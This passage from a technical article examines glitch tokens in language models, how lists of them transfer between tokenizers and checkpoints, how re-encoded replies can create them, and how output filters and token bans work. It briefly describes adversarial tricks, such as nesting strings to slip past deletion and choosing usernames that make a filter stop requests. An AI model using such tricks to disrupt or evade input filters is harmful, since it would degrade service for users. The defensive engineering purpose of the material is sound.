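Land and Bartolo's reports are more useful to a developer because each one covers a particular model. They list incomplete and unreachable tokens in separate tables, so a reader can tell a configuration mistake from a token that the model hardly saw in training. The collection was still growing when the paper appeared in 2024. The models it covers are now old, but Land and Bartolo also released the program that produces the reports. It works with models in the format of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, so a developer can make a report for a newer model.

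Tang and colleagues cover the most recent models, including Qwen3.8-27B, two versions of Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7-Flash. For their repair method, they built a table for each model that lists each glitch token's ID, its text, the IDs of normal tokens that can replace it, the number of tokens this adds, and a score for the replacement. The tables leave out glitch tokens for which they found no reliable replacement, so a filter based on them would miss those tokens.

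In early 2025, Willison pointed to glitch tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and R1, which use yet another vocabulary. The models misread one of these tokens, " Nameeee", in more than one way, so a list that recorded only one wrong answer would be misleading.

For closed models of 2026, the evidence is mainly individual reports. Tang and colleagues cite a post about GPT-6 on OpenAI's developer forum and a post by Hruss about Claude Opus 5. Hruss's post doesn't identify a faulty token. Developers who use these models will probably have to build their own lists by prompting the models through the API.

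### Spam in OpenAI's newer vocabulary

OpenAI's o200k vocabulary, used since GPT-4o, contains many Chinese phrases from gambling and pornographic websites. One token, "北京赛车怎么", begins a question about how to play the lottery game Beijing Racing. Another, "铁血网", is the name of a nationalist website for military enthusiasts. Such phrases must have been very frequent in the text OpenAI used to build the tokenizer.

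OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's weights, so outsiders could not check how much training these tokens received. That became partly possible with gpt-oss, a pair of OpenAI models with public weights. OpenAI's documentation for the models, *gpt-oss*, describes their tokenizer as o200k extended with tokens for formatting chats, which brings the vocabulary to 201,088 tokens.

Finke measured the length of every row in gpt-oss's embedding table. About 936 rows were very short, which suggests that their tokens never occurred in training. All but one of these tokens were either reserved for later use or single bytes. The exception was token 20373, a sequence of five bytes that may combine characters from two encodings.

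The Chinese spam tokens, by contrast, had some of the longest rows in the table, close to those of common English words such as " accordingly". Under Land and Bartolo's measure, under-trained tokens should have short rows. Finke could not explain the discrepancy, and a commenter objected that many factors affect row length. A developer who listed only the tokens with short rows would miss the spam tokens.

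Finke therefore also tested behaviour, asking five OpenAI models, four times each, to translate the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows and name the language. The published table lists 49 tokens. GPT-5 was right every time for 18 of them and never for 19. Claude 4, an Anthropic model included for comparison, was always right. The strings are therefore readable, and GPT-5 probably has difficulty because it receives each one as a single, poorly trained token.

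The results for gpt-oss are only a rough guide to GPT-5. GPT-5 always recognised five tokens that the larger gpt-oss model never did. Researchers can use public weights to choose which tokens to test in a closed model with the same vocabulary, but they have to run the test on the closed model itself.

GPT-5 tended to recognise the tokens that had more search results on GitHub (the correlation across OpenAI's models was 0.448). Some of the results were spam, and others were lists of strings to block. A later model could therefore learn some tokens from a published blocklist in its training data, which would make those entries obsolete. Finke's correlation cannot show that this has happened.

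### Why a list fails with another tokenizer

A token ID has no meaning without its tokenizer. For example, we can number the eight letters in the first section's toy vocabulary from 0 to 7 in alphabetical order (a, d, e, f, n, r, t, z) and then number the merged tokens in the order BPE created them. The username "zedfan" is then token 12.

Suppose a second developer removes the username from the text before building a tokenizer with five merges. The most frequent pairs now produce "fa", "fan", "ed", "red" and "fat". A third developer keeps the username but stops after four merges.

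| Tokenizer | Pieces of "zedfan" | IDs | Meaning of ID 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text, five merges | zedfan | 12 | zedfan |
| Username removed, five merges | z, ed, fan | 7, 10, 9 | fat |
| Original text, four merges | zed, fan | 11, 9 | No such token |

If the second developer copied a list that contained ID 12, a filter would flag the word "fat" and let "zedfan" through. Letting "zedfan" through would be harmless as long as the second model had seen its three pieces often enough in training. In that case, a filter that searched for the string "zedfan" would needlessly flag text that the model can process normally.

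Real tokenizers differ in the same way. In GPT-2's vocabulary, sixteen copies of "ÃÂ" are one token with the ID 23090, and a single copy is token 5808. According to Lao Mein, the tokenizer shared by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 has no token for even a single copy, and neither does GPT-4o's. Both split the string into smaller pieces, so a GPT-2 entry for it doesn't apply to these models.

Some strings fail under more than one tokenizer. " davidjl" is on the 2023 list, and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 also misread it, although they use a later vocabulary. Land and Bartolo found " ForCanBeConverted" among the under-trained tokens of Qwen1.5, StableLM2 and Llama 3, whose vocabularies overlap heavily. An old list is therefore a reasonable source of candidates for a related model, as long as someone tests them on that model.

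### Why the checkpoint matters too

Two models can share a vocabulary and still fail on different tokens. For example, Tang and colleagues counted 22,026 glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 15,878 in Llama-3.1-70B. Even if every glitch token of the 70B model were also on the 8B model's list, the other 6,148 entries on that list (28%) would be wrong for the 70B model. The share is higher if the 70B model has any glitch tokens that aren't on the 8B list.

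On the repetition test alone, at least 1,684 of the smaller model's 11,733 entries (14%) are still wrong for the larger one. Land and Bartolo's stricter test shows a bigger gap between two Cohere models that also share a vocabulary. They confirmed 306 tokens for Command R and 75 for the larger Command R+, so at least three quarters of the Command R list does not apply to Command R+.

A new version of a model can also make a list out of date. Qwen3.6-27B has 31,040 glitch tokens and Qwen3.8-27B has 29,451, although the two models have the same number of parameters and the same vocabulary size. At least 5% of the older model's list is therefore wrong for the newer one. Finke found a similar difference between OpenAI's models. GPT-5 never recognised 19 of the 49 Chinese tokens, while GPT-5 mini never recognised 32.

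These counts do not show which tokens differ, but vauban's *Tokenizer Embedding Analysis*, the documentation of a program that searches for adversarial prompts, gives a few examples. vauban's developers scanned samples of the vocabulary in two small Qwen2.5 models that share a tokenizer. The smaller model failed on "useRalative" and on fragments of Polish and Turkish words, and the larger one failed on "$PostalCodesNL" and on pieces of Arabic and Cyrillic text. This evidence is weak because the developers confirmed only 22 anomalous tokens and set a different threshold for each model. The documentation also misattributes Land and Bartolo's paper to Rumbelow and Watkins, so it may contain other mistakes.

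### What an entry has to record

An entry needs enough information for someone else to find the same token and repeat the test. The following example uses Land and Bartolo's result for GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's vocabulary:

| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer and version | GPT-2, with 143 placeholders added for GPT-J | The ID may belong to a different token |
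| Checkpoint | GPT-J 6B | The token may be harmless, as this one is in GPT-2 by the same test |
| Token ID | 43453 | A program has to guess how the tokenizer splits the string |
| Exact bytes | 20 53 6F 6C 69 64 47 6F 6C 64 4D 61 67 69 6B 61 72 70 | The leading space may get lost |
| Test failed | Probability below 1% after three repetitive prompts | Nobody can tell a reading failure from a spelling mistake |
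| Date | 2024 | The provider may have changed the model since |

The first byte, 20, is the space. Without it, GPT-2's tokenizer splits the name in two. The space can also come from the sentence around the name. Vice's reporters asked ChatGPT to repeat "TheNitromeFan" without a leading space and still got "182". If they typed the name without quotation marks, the ordinary space before it would have produced the token. A list that drops leading spaces would not show that the token depends on one.

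Bytes are also necessary because different tokens can look the same on screen. Rumbelow and Watkins printed the 50 GPT-J tokens closest to the centre of the embedding space, and 13 of them appear as the same replacement symbol, "�". Their IDs are 124, 125 and 177 to 187, which in GPT-2's numbering stand for the 13 byte values that never occur in valid UTF-8 text. Without the IDs, a reader couldn't tell which token each of the 13 symbols stood for.

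Naming the test matters because a list made for one purpose can be far too long for another. Nearly a quarter of the entries for Llama-3.1-8B are tokens that the model can repeat and spell but whose characters it miscounts. An application that only has to copy product names could drop these entries from the list, provided the list records which task each token failed.

The date matters most for closed models, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. ChatGPT gave three different responses to " Smartstocks" within weeks of each other. For an open model, a checksum of the weights file identifies the checkpoint more reliably than a date.

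## How could a glitch token get from a model's output into a context window?

OWASP's advice to scan a model's output assumes that glitch tokens can get from the output into the next input, even though a model almost never writes a severely under-trained token. Glitch tokens most likely get there because many applications store a reply as text and encode it again on the next turn. The tokenizer may then join several ordinary tokens from the reply into one glitch token.

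### Why a model rarely writes an under-trained token

A model scores the next token from a list of numbers, h. As explained in the first section, training pushes the output embeddings of absent tokens in a common direction, away from h. Land and Bartolo suggest that h comes to include a constant component in the opposite direction, which would give every absent token a very low score in any context.

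Suppose h has a component of 10 along this direction, an absent token's output embedding has a component of −3, and the correct token's has none. If the two tokens' scores are otherwise equal, the absent token's score is 30 points lower, which makes it e³⁰, or about ten trillion, times less likely than the correct one. Many applications also use top-p sampling, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens, for example those that together make up 95% of the probability. This would exclude the absent token entirely.

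However, many tokens on glitch token lists are not severely under-trained. Tang and colleagues, for example, include tokens that a model can repeat but whose characters it can't spell out or count correctly. The model probably writes many of these in normal replies.

Examples in the prompt can also help a model reproduce a glitch token. *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, a follow-up to the original 2023 post, describes a test that gave three older models three examples of correctly copied strings, then one of 85 anomalous tokens to copy. The smallest GPT-2 model copied 18 of the 85, GPT-2 XL copied 43 and GPT-J copied 17. However, a correct copy doesn't prove that the model produced the single token, because it could have produced the same text from several shorter tokens.

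### How re-encoding creates a glitch token

Decoding joins the text of the tokens in order and ignores the merge rules, so many different sequences of IDs can produce the same text. Encoding applies the merge rules and always gives the same sequence for the same text, which researchers call the canonical sequence. *FragToken* (2026) defines a sequence as non-canonical if decoding it and encoding the result gives different IDs. A model can produce such a sequence because it generates one ID at a time and nothing forces it to follow the merge rules.

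*Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from GPT-2's vocabulary. If a model writes the tokens "th" and "e" (400, 68), re-encoding turns them into "the" (1169). "Tha", "n" and "ks" (12898, 77, 591) become "thanks" (27547). The new sequence can also be longer, as when "Th" and "inging" (817, 14146) become "T", "hing" and "ing" (51, 722, 278).

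The same process could produce " SolidGoldMagikarp". Suppose a chat application uses a model with GPT-2's vocabulary that can almost never output this token, as Land and Bartolo found for GPT-J. A user asks for a username based on the words "solid", "gold" and "Magikarp", a Pokémon.

1. The model writes "Try SolidGoldMagikarp". For simplicity, assume that it writes the name one character at a time. With the space before it, the name takes 18 tokens: 220, 50, 78, 75, 72, 67, 38, 78, 75, 67, 44, 64, 70, 72, 74, 64, 81, 79.
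2. The server decodes these IDs and returns the text to the application, which stores it.
3. The user replies "Make it shorter", and the application sends the whole conversation back as text.
4. The tokenizer encodes the text from the beginning. Its merge rules join the 18 characters into one token, 43453.
5. The model reads 43453 and may misread the name that it wrote itself.

In practice, the model would probably write longer pieces, such as "Gold". The result would be the same, because the tokenizer receives only the text, not the original IDs.

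The character before the name decides which tokens the model reads:

| Before the name | Example | IDs of the name after re-encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Try SolidGoldMagikarp | 43453 (includes the space) |
| Slash | u/SolidGoldMagikarp | 46933, 42202 |
| Quotation mark | "SolidGoldMagikarp" | 46933, 42202 |
| Line break | The name on its own line | 46933, 42202 |

The versions without a space are not necessarily safe, because *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* lists a count of zero for "GoldMagikarp" (42202) too.

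Unreachable tokens never appear this way, and leftovers such as " practition" rarely do. Complete usernames and identifiers are more likely to cause problems.

The model also has to write the string. If the user's message had contained " SolidGoldMagikarp" as a single token, the model would probably have misread it and written something else. The model needs to get the spelling from another form of the name, such as three separate words or a web address that contains "solid-gold-magikarp".

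### How often does re-encoding change the tokens?

Developers have studied re-encoding mainly because it interferes with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own scored answers. If the training program receives an answer as text and encodes it again, it may train the model on tokens that the model did not write. The Agent Lightning team at Microsoft Research gives an example in *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. The model may write "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", while the tokenizer splits the word into "HAV" and "ING".

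Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often this happens. They had four open models answer 256 prompts eight times each in three settings: addition, GSM8K school mathematics problems with the usual chat formatting, and GSM8K problems without it. They then decoded each answer, encoded the text again and compared the new token IDs with the original ones. The table shows the share of answers that changed.

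| Model | Addition | GSM8K | GSM8K with chat formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.20% | 4.05% | 5.18% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.05% | 0.39% | 0.15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34% | 0.24% | 0.05% |

Re-encoding changed 219 of 24,576 answers (0.9%), most of them from the smallest model. The changed answers differed in only 2.6 tokens on average, and at most 0.08% of the tokens differed in any setting. The IDs differed in 274 places. Re-encoding merged tokens in 201 of them, as happens with " SolidGoldMagikarp", moved a boundary between tokens in 65 and split tokens in 8.

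Those answers were short and in English, and rates may be higher in other languages. For *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2025) asked models to translate, correct or rephrase short Wikipedia texts, ran each prompt 100 times, and looked for identical answers with different token counts. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, wrote the same German sentence once in 26 tokens and once in 28. In Turkish and Swahili, the GPT-5 model they tested wrote identical text in different numbers of tokens for at least 7% of the prompts. They found no such pairs in German for Google's Gemini, although a few of its answers (fewer than 1%) were non-canonical.

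Chatzi and colleagues also found that once a model writes a word in non-canonical pieces, it usually writes the word in the same pieces later in that answer. A name that appears ten times in a reply could therefore become ten glitch tokens on the next turn.

Vieira and colleagues calculated how much a model's predictions improve if it can write only canonical sequences, and their results imply much higher rates. If a share Z of the model's texts is canonical and we rule out the rest, the probability of each remaining text rises by a factor of 1/Z, and the prediction loss falls by log₂(1/Z) bits. For Llama-3.1-8B, the loss fell by 1.4 bits per text, so Z is about 2⁻¹·⁴, or 38%, and about 62% of the texts contain at least one non-canonical split.

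The two results differ partly because the studies used different methods. Dong and Qin used top-p sampling, which removes most of the unlikely splits, and their answers had at most 200 tokens. Vieira and colleagues considered everything the model could write without a prompt, and a single unusual split makes a whole text non-canonical. Their test for canonical sequences also makes occasional mistakes. Dong and Qin's figures are probably closer to what a typical application would see in English.

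None of these researchers counted glitch tokens, and an average rate is a poor estimate for them. A model usually writes a well-trained word as its canonical token, so re-encoding changes nothing. But when a word's canonical token is under-trained, the model can hardly write that token. Suppose the model gives " SolidGoldMagikarp" a probability of one in a billion as a single token and one in 10,000 as a series of pieces. When it writes the name, it uses pieces 99.999% of the time, and re-encoding turns them into the glitch token each time. This route is still rare because models seldom write such names at all.

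This conclusion is only a deduction from how tokenizers work. The closest observation involves special tokens. In Dong and Qin's audit, three of Llama's answers spelled out a control marker in ordinary tokens, and re-encoding the text produced the real marker. The counts above exclude these answers.

### Which applications re-encode a model's output?

A reply is re-encoded into tokens if the application sends it back to the server as text, as most chat interfaces do. According to vLLM, the common chat format, which OpenAI introduced, has historically returned only text, and many programs built on it can't convert text to tokens themselves.

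The alternative is to keep the original IDs. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) compares two ways to run a model that uses tools. In the more common one, the program keeps a list of messages and encodes the whole list before each call to the model. In the other, it adds the model's IDs to a running sequence and decodes them only to check whether the model has requested a tool. The post's rule is to "never re-encode tokens you've decoded". This way, the 18 tokens in the username example would stay the same, and 43453 would never appear.

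Developers have adopted this method mainly for training. LMSYS (2026), a research organisation that develops software for running models, calls it Token-In-Token-Out and defines it as a way to ensure that the training program evaluates exactly the tokens the model read and wrote. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the IDs with the text on request. A developer who uses a commercial model through an interface that accepts only messages cannot send the IDs back, and should assume that the provider re-encodes earlier replies.

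In a program that uses tools, a model's output can re-enter its context window before the user writes again. NVIDIA's *openai compatible http server on policy correction*, a documentation page for developers who train models, describes a request in which the model calls a tool, reads the result, calls another tool and then answers. This takes three separate calls to the model, and the second and third include the model's earlier output. Within a single call, the model continues from the exact tokens it has just written, so they don't need to be re-encoded.

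### Other routes from a model's output

A glitch token can enter one model's context through another model's output. Models with different tokenizers can't exchange token IDs, so they have to exchange text, and a string that the first model handles normally may be a glitch token for the second. In Finke's test, for example, Claude 4 recognised all the Chinese spam phrases that GPT-5 could not read. If Claude quoted one of them in a report for GPT-5, GPT-5 would probably misread it. A filter on Claude's output would therefore need a list of GPT-5's glitch tokens. Finke gave the phrases to each model directly, and nobody has shown this happening between two models.

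According to Hugging Face, coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex replace older turns with a short summary when a conversation nears the limit of the context window. Some systems also give part of a task to a second copy of the model and keep only its summary. If the program adds the summary as text, the tokenizer encodes it again, even if the program had kept the original token IDs until then.

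An application with memory might save a user's chosen name and load it into every later conversation. If the name is a glitch token, the model would read it each time. A harmless name could also become a glitch token if the developer switches to a model with a different tokenizer, even though the saved text stays the same.

**Changes in spacing.** Programs often convert a model's request for a tool into structured data and then back into text. The vLLM project warns that this can change the spaces and formatting. Dong and Qin tried nine such conversions, reordering a request's fields or changing the spacing between them, and every one changed the text. This matters for glitch tokens that begin with a space. In a record such as `{"user":"SolidGoldMagikarp"}`, the name follows a quotation mark, so the tokenizer splits the name in two. If a program displays the same record as `user: SolidGoldMagikarp`,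 the name and the space before it become token 43453.

**Text joined at a boundary.** An application can also supply the token's leading space. Suppose the model replies with only "SolidGoldMagikarp" and the application inserts the reply after "Username: " in the next prompt. The reply alone encodes as 46933 and 42202, but the combined text contains 43453. A check of the reply's IDs before insertion would therefore miss the glitch token.

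*Broken Tokens?* (2025) points out that BPE tokens do not normally cross word boundaries, so these merges can happen only where the two texts join within a word or between a space and the word after it. Two chat messages can't merge if special tokens separate them. Dong and Qin checked 8,564 points in GSM8K's worked solutions where a calculator's result follows the model's text. Encoding both parts together changed the tokens at 19 of them (0.2%), each time by merging an equals sign with the decimal point or minus sign at the start of the result. They did not check whether any of the merged tokens was a glitch token.

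### Text that does not come from the model

A glitch token can get into the context window much more simply through users' messages, web pages, code files and tool results. If the text contains the right string, the tokenizer encodes it as a glitch token, even if no model wrote it. Scanning the model's output can't prevent this, because the token is already in the context window when the model starts to reply.

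Users have seen this happen many times. Willison's example of GPT-4 misreading " davidjl" came from an ordinary prompt, and the leading space was again necessary. Tang and colleagues warn that glitch strings can also occur in product names, database fields and code. A programming assistant might read a 5,000-token file and write a 100-token change, so it would encounter far more unfamiliar text in its input than in its own replies.

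A model's output may not show that its input contained a glitch token. If a web page mentions " SolidGoldMagikarp" and the model calls it "distribute" in its summary, a scan of the summary would find only ordinary words and miss the mistake.

The evidence for the different routes is uneven:

| Route | What people have observed | What is only deduced |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | Models misread glitch tokens in prompts | |
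| Web page, code or tool result | Models fail on glitch tokens in test prompts that contain code | Retrieved text causes the same failures in working applications |
| Model writes the glitch token itself | Models can repeat many of the milder glitch tokens | They write these as single tokens in normal replies |
| Re-encoded reply | Re-encoding merges ordinary tokens | The merged token is sometimes a glitch token |
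| Second model | Models differ in which strings they can read | One model passes such a string to another |
| Summary or memory | Programs replace earlier turns with summaries | A summary or saved note contains such a string |
| Joined text | Tokens merge where a tool's result begins | The merge sometimes produces a glitch token |

No published case seems to show a severely under-trained token passing from a model's output back into its context window. A developer who runs an open model could check fairly easily by saving the token IDs of each reply, re-encoding the stored text, and counting the listed glitch tokens that appear only in the re-encoded version.

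## How is an output filter built, and what does it miss?

An output filter encodes the model's next input, compares the token IDs with a list of known glitch tokens, and warns about, changes or blocks any it finds. OWASP recommends this in one sentence but doesn't explain how to do it. The most important design choice is to scan the whole input after the application assembles it, because a glitch token can form where the model's reply meets other text. The filter also has to use the tokenizer and glitch token list for the model that will read the text, which may not be the model that wrote it.

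### The algorithm

The filter runs just before each call to a model. In the pseudocode below, `parts` holds the pieces of the next input in order (instructions, earlier messages, documents and tool results), each labeled with its source.

```
function filter_input(parts, model):
    repeat up to 3 times:
        text, sources = assemble(parts)
        ids, positions = encode(text, model.tokenizer)
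        hits = listed tokens in ids that have no "keep" or "split" mark
        if there are no hits:
            return ids, with the "split" tokens replaced
        for each hit, from the last to the first:
            source = sources at the hit's position
            action = choose_action(hit, source)
            write_log(model, hit, source, action)
            if action is "stop":     return nothing
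            if action is "warn":     add a note to parts, mark the hit "keep"
            if action is "split":    mark the hit "split"
            if action is "rewrite" or "delete":
                                     edit parts at the hit's position
    return nothing
```

A hit can have more than one source. In the previous section's example, the application inserts the model's reply, "SolidGoldMagikarp", after "Username: ", and the combined text produces token 43453. The application supplied the token's first character, the space, and the model wrote the other 17, so the log should list both as sources.

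The filter encodes the text again after every round of edits, because an edit can create a new glitch token. In the first section's toy vocabulary, the tokenizer splits "zedzedfanfan" into "zed", "zedfan" and "fan" (tokens 11, 12 and 9). If the filter deletes the glitch token in the middle, the remaining text is "zedfan", which is token 12 again. An attacker could nest the string several times, so if three rounds don't remove every glitch token, the filter stops and doesn't send the input.

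Splitting a glitch token changes the token IDs but not the text. The filter therefore has to split tokens last, because encoding the text again would restore the glitch token.

The log is useful even if the filter never changes anything. A developer could run the filter for a few weeks with every action set to "keep" and see which entries cause the most hits and whether any hits come from the model's own output.

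The scan is fast enough that there is little reason to check only part of the input. Tang and colleagues' repair method, GlitchPatch, looks up every input token in a table of known glitch tokens. Looking up the tokens and rebuilding the sequence took an average of 0.23 milliseconds per request for 512-token prompts.

### Matching IDs instead of strings

A simpler filter could search the text for the listed strings without using a tokenizer, but it would also flag ordinary words, because many glitch tokens are fragments that tokenizers use to build those words. A search for "rastructure", a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B, flags every "Infrastructure", which the model reads as a single normal token. The tokenizer produces the ID for "rastructure" only when the fragment is left on its own, for example when a line break in a badly converted PDF separates it from "Inf".

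By Lao Mein's counts, searching OpenWebText for the string " practition" would return at least 24,601 hits, but only 13 of them, about one in 1,900, are GPT-2's glitch token.

A developer could reduce these false alarms by matching only whole words. But then the search would miss the misspelling "practitionerr", in which the tokenizer does leave " practition" as a separate token.

Incomplete tokens are even harder to find with a string search because they aren't text. If a token consists of two of the three bytes of a Chinese character, a search for those two bytes flags every character that contains them, including common ones with their own tokens. Some tokenizers also alter the text before encoding it, for example by replacing unusual characters with standard ones, so a listed string can appear in the encoded version even if it was missing from the original.

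None of this applies if the provider keeps its tokenizer secret, because the developer has no IDs to match. The best substitute is probably a search for whole words, including any leading space. The search should cover only long, distinctive strings such as usernames, because short fragments would flag too much ordinary text.

### What to do with a hit

The right action depends on whether the exact text matters, and it usually does for code, names, quotations and links.

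| Action | Code | Names | Quotations | Links | Possible if the API accepts only text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Yes |
| Rewrite | Breaks unless the program changes every occurrence and later restores it | A placeholder can work | No longer exact | Usually breaks | Yes |
| Delete | Usually breaks | The person or product disappears | No longer exact | Breaks | Yes |
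| Split into other tokens | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | No |
| Stop | Unchanged, but the task is unfinished | Same | Same | Same | Yes |

Deleting the token is the riskiest choice because the result can look normal. "Send the refund to SolidGoldMagikarp today" becomes "Send the refund to today", and the model may fill the gap with the name of another customer from earlier in the conversation.

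A rewrite that helps the model read the text can still damage it. Adding a space to "fortawesome", for example, lets the model recognise the icon library but breaks any installation command or web address that contains the name. An invisible character would break them too, and a person looking for the fault couldn't see it. Tang and colleagues rule out all such edits in their method and leave a glitch token unchanged if they have no suitable replacement.

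The most useful rewrite is a placeholder. The application could replace the username with "customer_1", let the model write the reply, and then restore the username. This works when the model only has to repeat the name. It fails if the user asks for a shorter version of the name, because the model's input doesn't include the spelling.

A warning could be a short note in the input that spells the name with hyphens, as in "S-o-l-i-d-G-o-l-d". The hyphens are needed because writing the string normally may add the same glitch token again. There seems to be no published test of whether such notes help. A model that can't read the token might copy the spelling from the note, but it could also ignore the note or use the hyphenated form in its answer.

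Splitting a glitch token into smaller tokens is the only action that keeps the text the same but changes the tokens the model receives. It requires a server that accepts token IDs, which developers can set up if they run an open model. If an API accepts only text, the provider encodes the text again and the glitch token returns. How the token is split also matters, because simple splitting rules fix fewer than half of glitch tokens in most of Tang and colleagues' tests.

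Stopping makes sense before an action that is hard to reverse, such as sending money, but it also gives an attacker an easy way to disrupt the application. A user could choose a username that makes the filter stop, and one listed string in a shared document could block every request that retrieves the document. Hupfauer feared a similar outage from glitch tokens themselves.

Filtering the model's own replies can also leave the user and the model with different versions of the same text. The user has normally already seen the reply, so the filter changes only the copy that the model will read. If the user then writes "make the second name shorter", the edited copy may have a different second name or none at all. The application should keep both the original and the edited copy.

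For most applications, splitting is the best action where it is available. Otherwise, a developer could use placeholders for names that come from a database, leave code and quotations unchanged but log them, and stop only before irreversible steps.

### Bans during generation

Many APIs and programs let a developer forbid certain tokens while the model writes. This can't keep a glitch token out of the next input, so it doesn't replace scanning the text afterwards.

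In its API, OpenAI offers a setting called logit bias, which takes a list of token IDs with a number between −100 and 100 for each. As OpenAI's documentation explains, the API adds this number to the token's score before it picks the next token. With a bias bᵢ for token i, the probability becomes

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ + bᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ + bⱼ)

A logit bias of −100 multiplies the token's odds by e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. According to OpenAI's guide, this blocks the token "in most cases". Other programs set the token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability exactly zero. Hugging Face's *Utilities for Generation* describes several functions that exclude tokens this way, but the ones it explains in detail remove unlikely tokens rather than tokens on a fixed list.

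Each ban applies to one token ID, so different forms of a word need separate bans. The guide's first example blocks "time" with the ID 2435 and " time" with the ID 640. Those IDs come from GPT-2's vocabulary, but the sample code calls GPT-3.5-turbo, which uses a later vocabulary. A developer who copied the code would probably ban two unrelated tokens. The same mistake is easy to make with a published list of glitch tokens.

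Banning one token ID doesn't stop the model from writing the same string with other tokens. In the toy vocabulary, the model can write "zed" in three ways (z-e-d, z-ed or zed) and "fan" in three ways (f-a-n, fa-n or fan). If the developer bans token 12, the model can still write "zedfan" in 3 × 3 = 9 ways, and re-encoding turns all of them into token 12. " SolidGoldMagikarp" has 17 gaps between characters where a token could end, so it could have up to 2¹⁷, or 131,072, splits if every piece were in the vocabulary.

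Banning a severely under-trained token has almost no effect. With the probabilities assumed in the previous section, the ban reduces the total chance of the name appearing by about 0.001%. If a milder glitch token is banned, the model may write the same text using shorter tokens.

Some software can ban longer sequences or strings:

- **Lists of ID sequences.** MindNLP, a language-processing library, accepts a list of forbidden words in which each entry is a sequence of token IDs. This can block one way of splitting a name, but the developer would have to list all the others too.
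- **Lists of strings.** NVIDIA's *Source code for tensorrt_llm.sampling_params* has separate settings for forbidden strings and forbidden IDs. vLLM's *Sampling Parameters* also has a setting that takes forbidden words as strings. A developer should test whether such a setting catches every split, because a program may convert each string to a single sequence of IDs and block only that sequence.
- **Stop strings.** NVIDIA's software can also end the reply when a given string appears, and by default it leaves that string out of the result. A check of this kind on the decoded text can catch a name written in pieces. However, a reply about infrastructure would end in the middle of a word if "rastructure" were on the list.

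If a string ban does work, the model can't write the banned string even when the user needs it. A customer whose username is on the list would never see it spelled correctly in a reply. String bans therefore suit text that should never appear in any reply, which describes few glitch tokens.

In the same entry, OWASP also recommends that developers restrict access to logit bias, because attackers can use details of a model's scores to copy parts of it. An application that uses bans should set them on its own server and not let users change them.

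### How many false alarms to expect

Even an ID filter flags many tokens that cause no harm, and a long list can flag most of an application's outputs. Let r be the share of ordinary tokens that are on the list. If hits occur independently, the chance that an output of n tokens contains at least one is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The table gives this chance for an output of 2,000 tokens at four assumed values of r.

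| Ordinary tokens on the list | Average hits per output | Outputs with at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.2% |

The highest of these rates is not extreme for a broad list. At the 2.22% rate that Li and colleagues measured in shared ChatGPT conversations, a filter would flag about 44 tokens in every 2,000-token output. That rate is a good guide to how often a filter would react, but a poor one to how often a model makes mistakes, because the filter flags a listed token whether or not the model misreads it.

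Tang and colleagues' benchmark counts suggest a lower rate. Their broad lists matched something in 1.9% of all questions and 7.6% of programming problems. Assuming 150 tokens per question, an output of 2,000 tokens is about 13.3 times as long. The chance of at least one match would be 1 − 0.981¹³·³, or 23%, for text like the average question, and 65% for text like the programming problems. These are rough estimates because replies may contain different words from questions.

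The independence assumption probably makes the percentages somewhat too high. Glitch tokens tend to occur together, for example when a reply repeats the same username ten times, so the same number of hits will usually occur in fewer outputs.

A developer also needs to know how many of the flagged outputs matter. Suppose one output in 10,000 contains a glitch token that would cause a mistake, and that both a long and a short list include that token. The long list, which also matches one ordinary token in 1,000, flags about 8,650 of the 10,000 outputs. The short list, which matches one ordinary token in a million, flags about 21. A person could check 21 outputs but wouldn't keep checking thousands.

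Severely under-trained tokens should be rare in ordinary replies because they were nearly absent from a huge amount of training text. Land and Bartolo's reports are the closest thing to a list of such tokens.

A filter with a short list can use warnings, manual checks or stops. With a long list, these actions would make the application nearly unusable, and only splitting is practical because it leaves the text intact. But a short list omits many tokens that a model often copies incorrectly, and an application that handles product codes might need them on its list. The developer could start with the tokens that fail a repetition test and remove any that appear often in ordinary replies without causing errors.

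The developer can easily measure r by encoding a few thousand saved replies, counting the listed tokens and dividing by the total number of tokens. If a few entries account for most of the hits, the developer can test them in the application's own prompts to see whether they belong on the list.

### Existing tools

No published tool seems to scan a model's output for known glitch tokens before the output re-enters the context window, and there seems to be no published test of such a filter. Several tools do something related.

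GlitchPatch works most like an output filter, since it checks the input's token IDs against a list for one model. But it is designed to repair input, and it treats all text the same, whether it comes from a user, a document or an earlier reply. Tang and colleagues did not test a conversation in which the glitch token came from the model's own output.

In their earlier paper, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues also repair the model, editing its embeddings to reduce unsafe answers. Land and Bartolo suggest that lists of under-trained tokens could help developers clean unwanted inputs, but they don't build or test a filter.

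The nearest thing to an output filter is part of lean-ctx, a program that shortens text for AI coding tools to save tokens. This part cleans up faulty text, such as long runs of the same symbol, that a summarising model can produce when it fails to process its input correctly. It searches for patterns and has no list of glitch tokens. Version 3.6.23 also treated runs of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters as a sign of faulty output. Version 3.7.4 looks for these characters only in combination with garbage, and according to its documentation, text that mixes them with English can be legitimate. The developers had probably found that the broader rule damaged normal text, which a long list of glitch tokens could also do.

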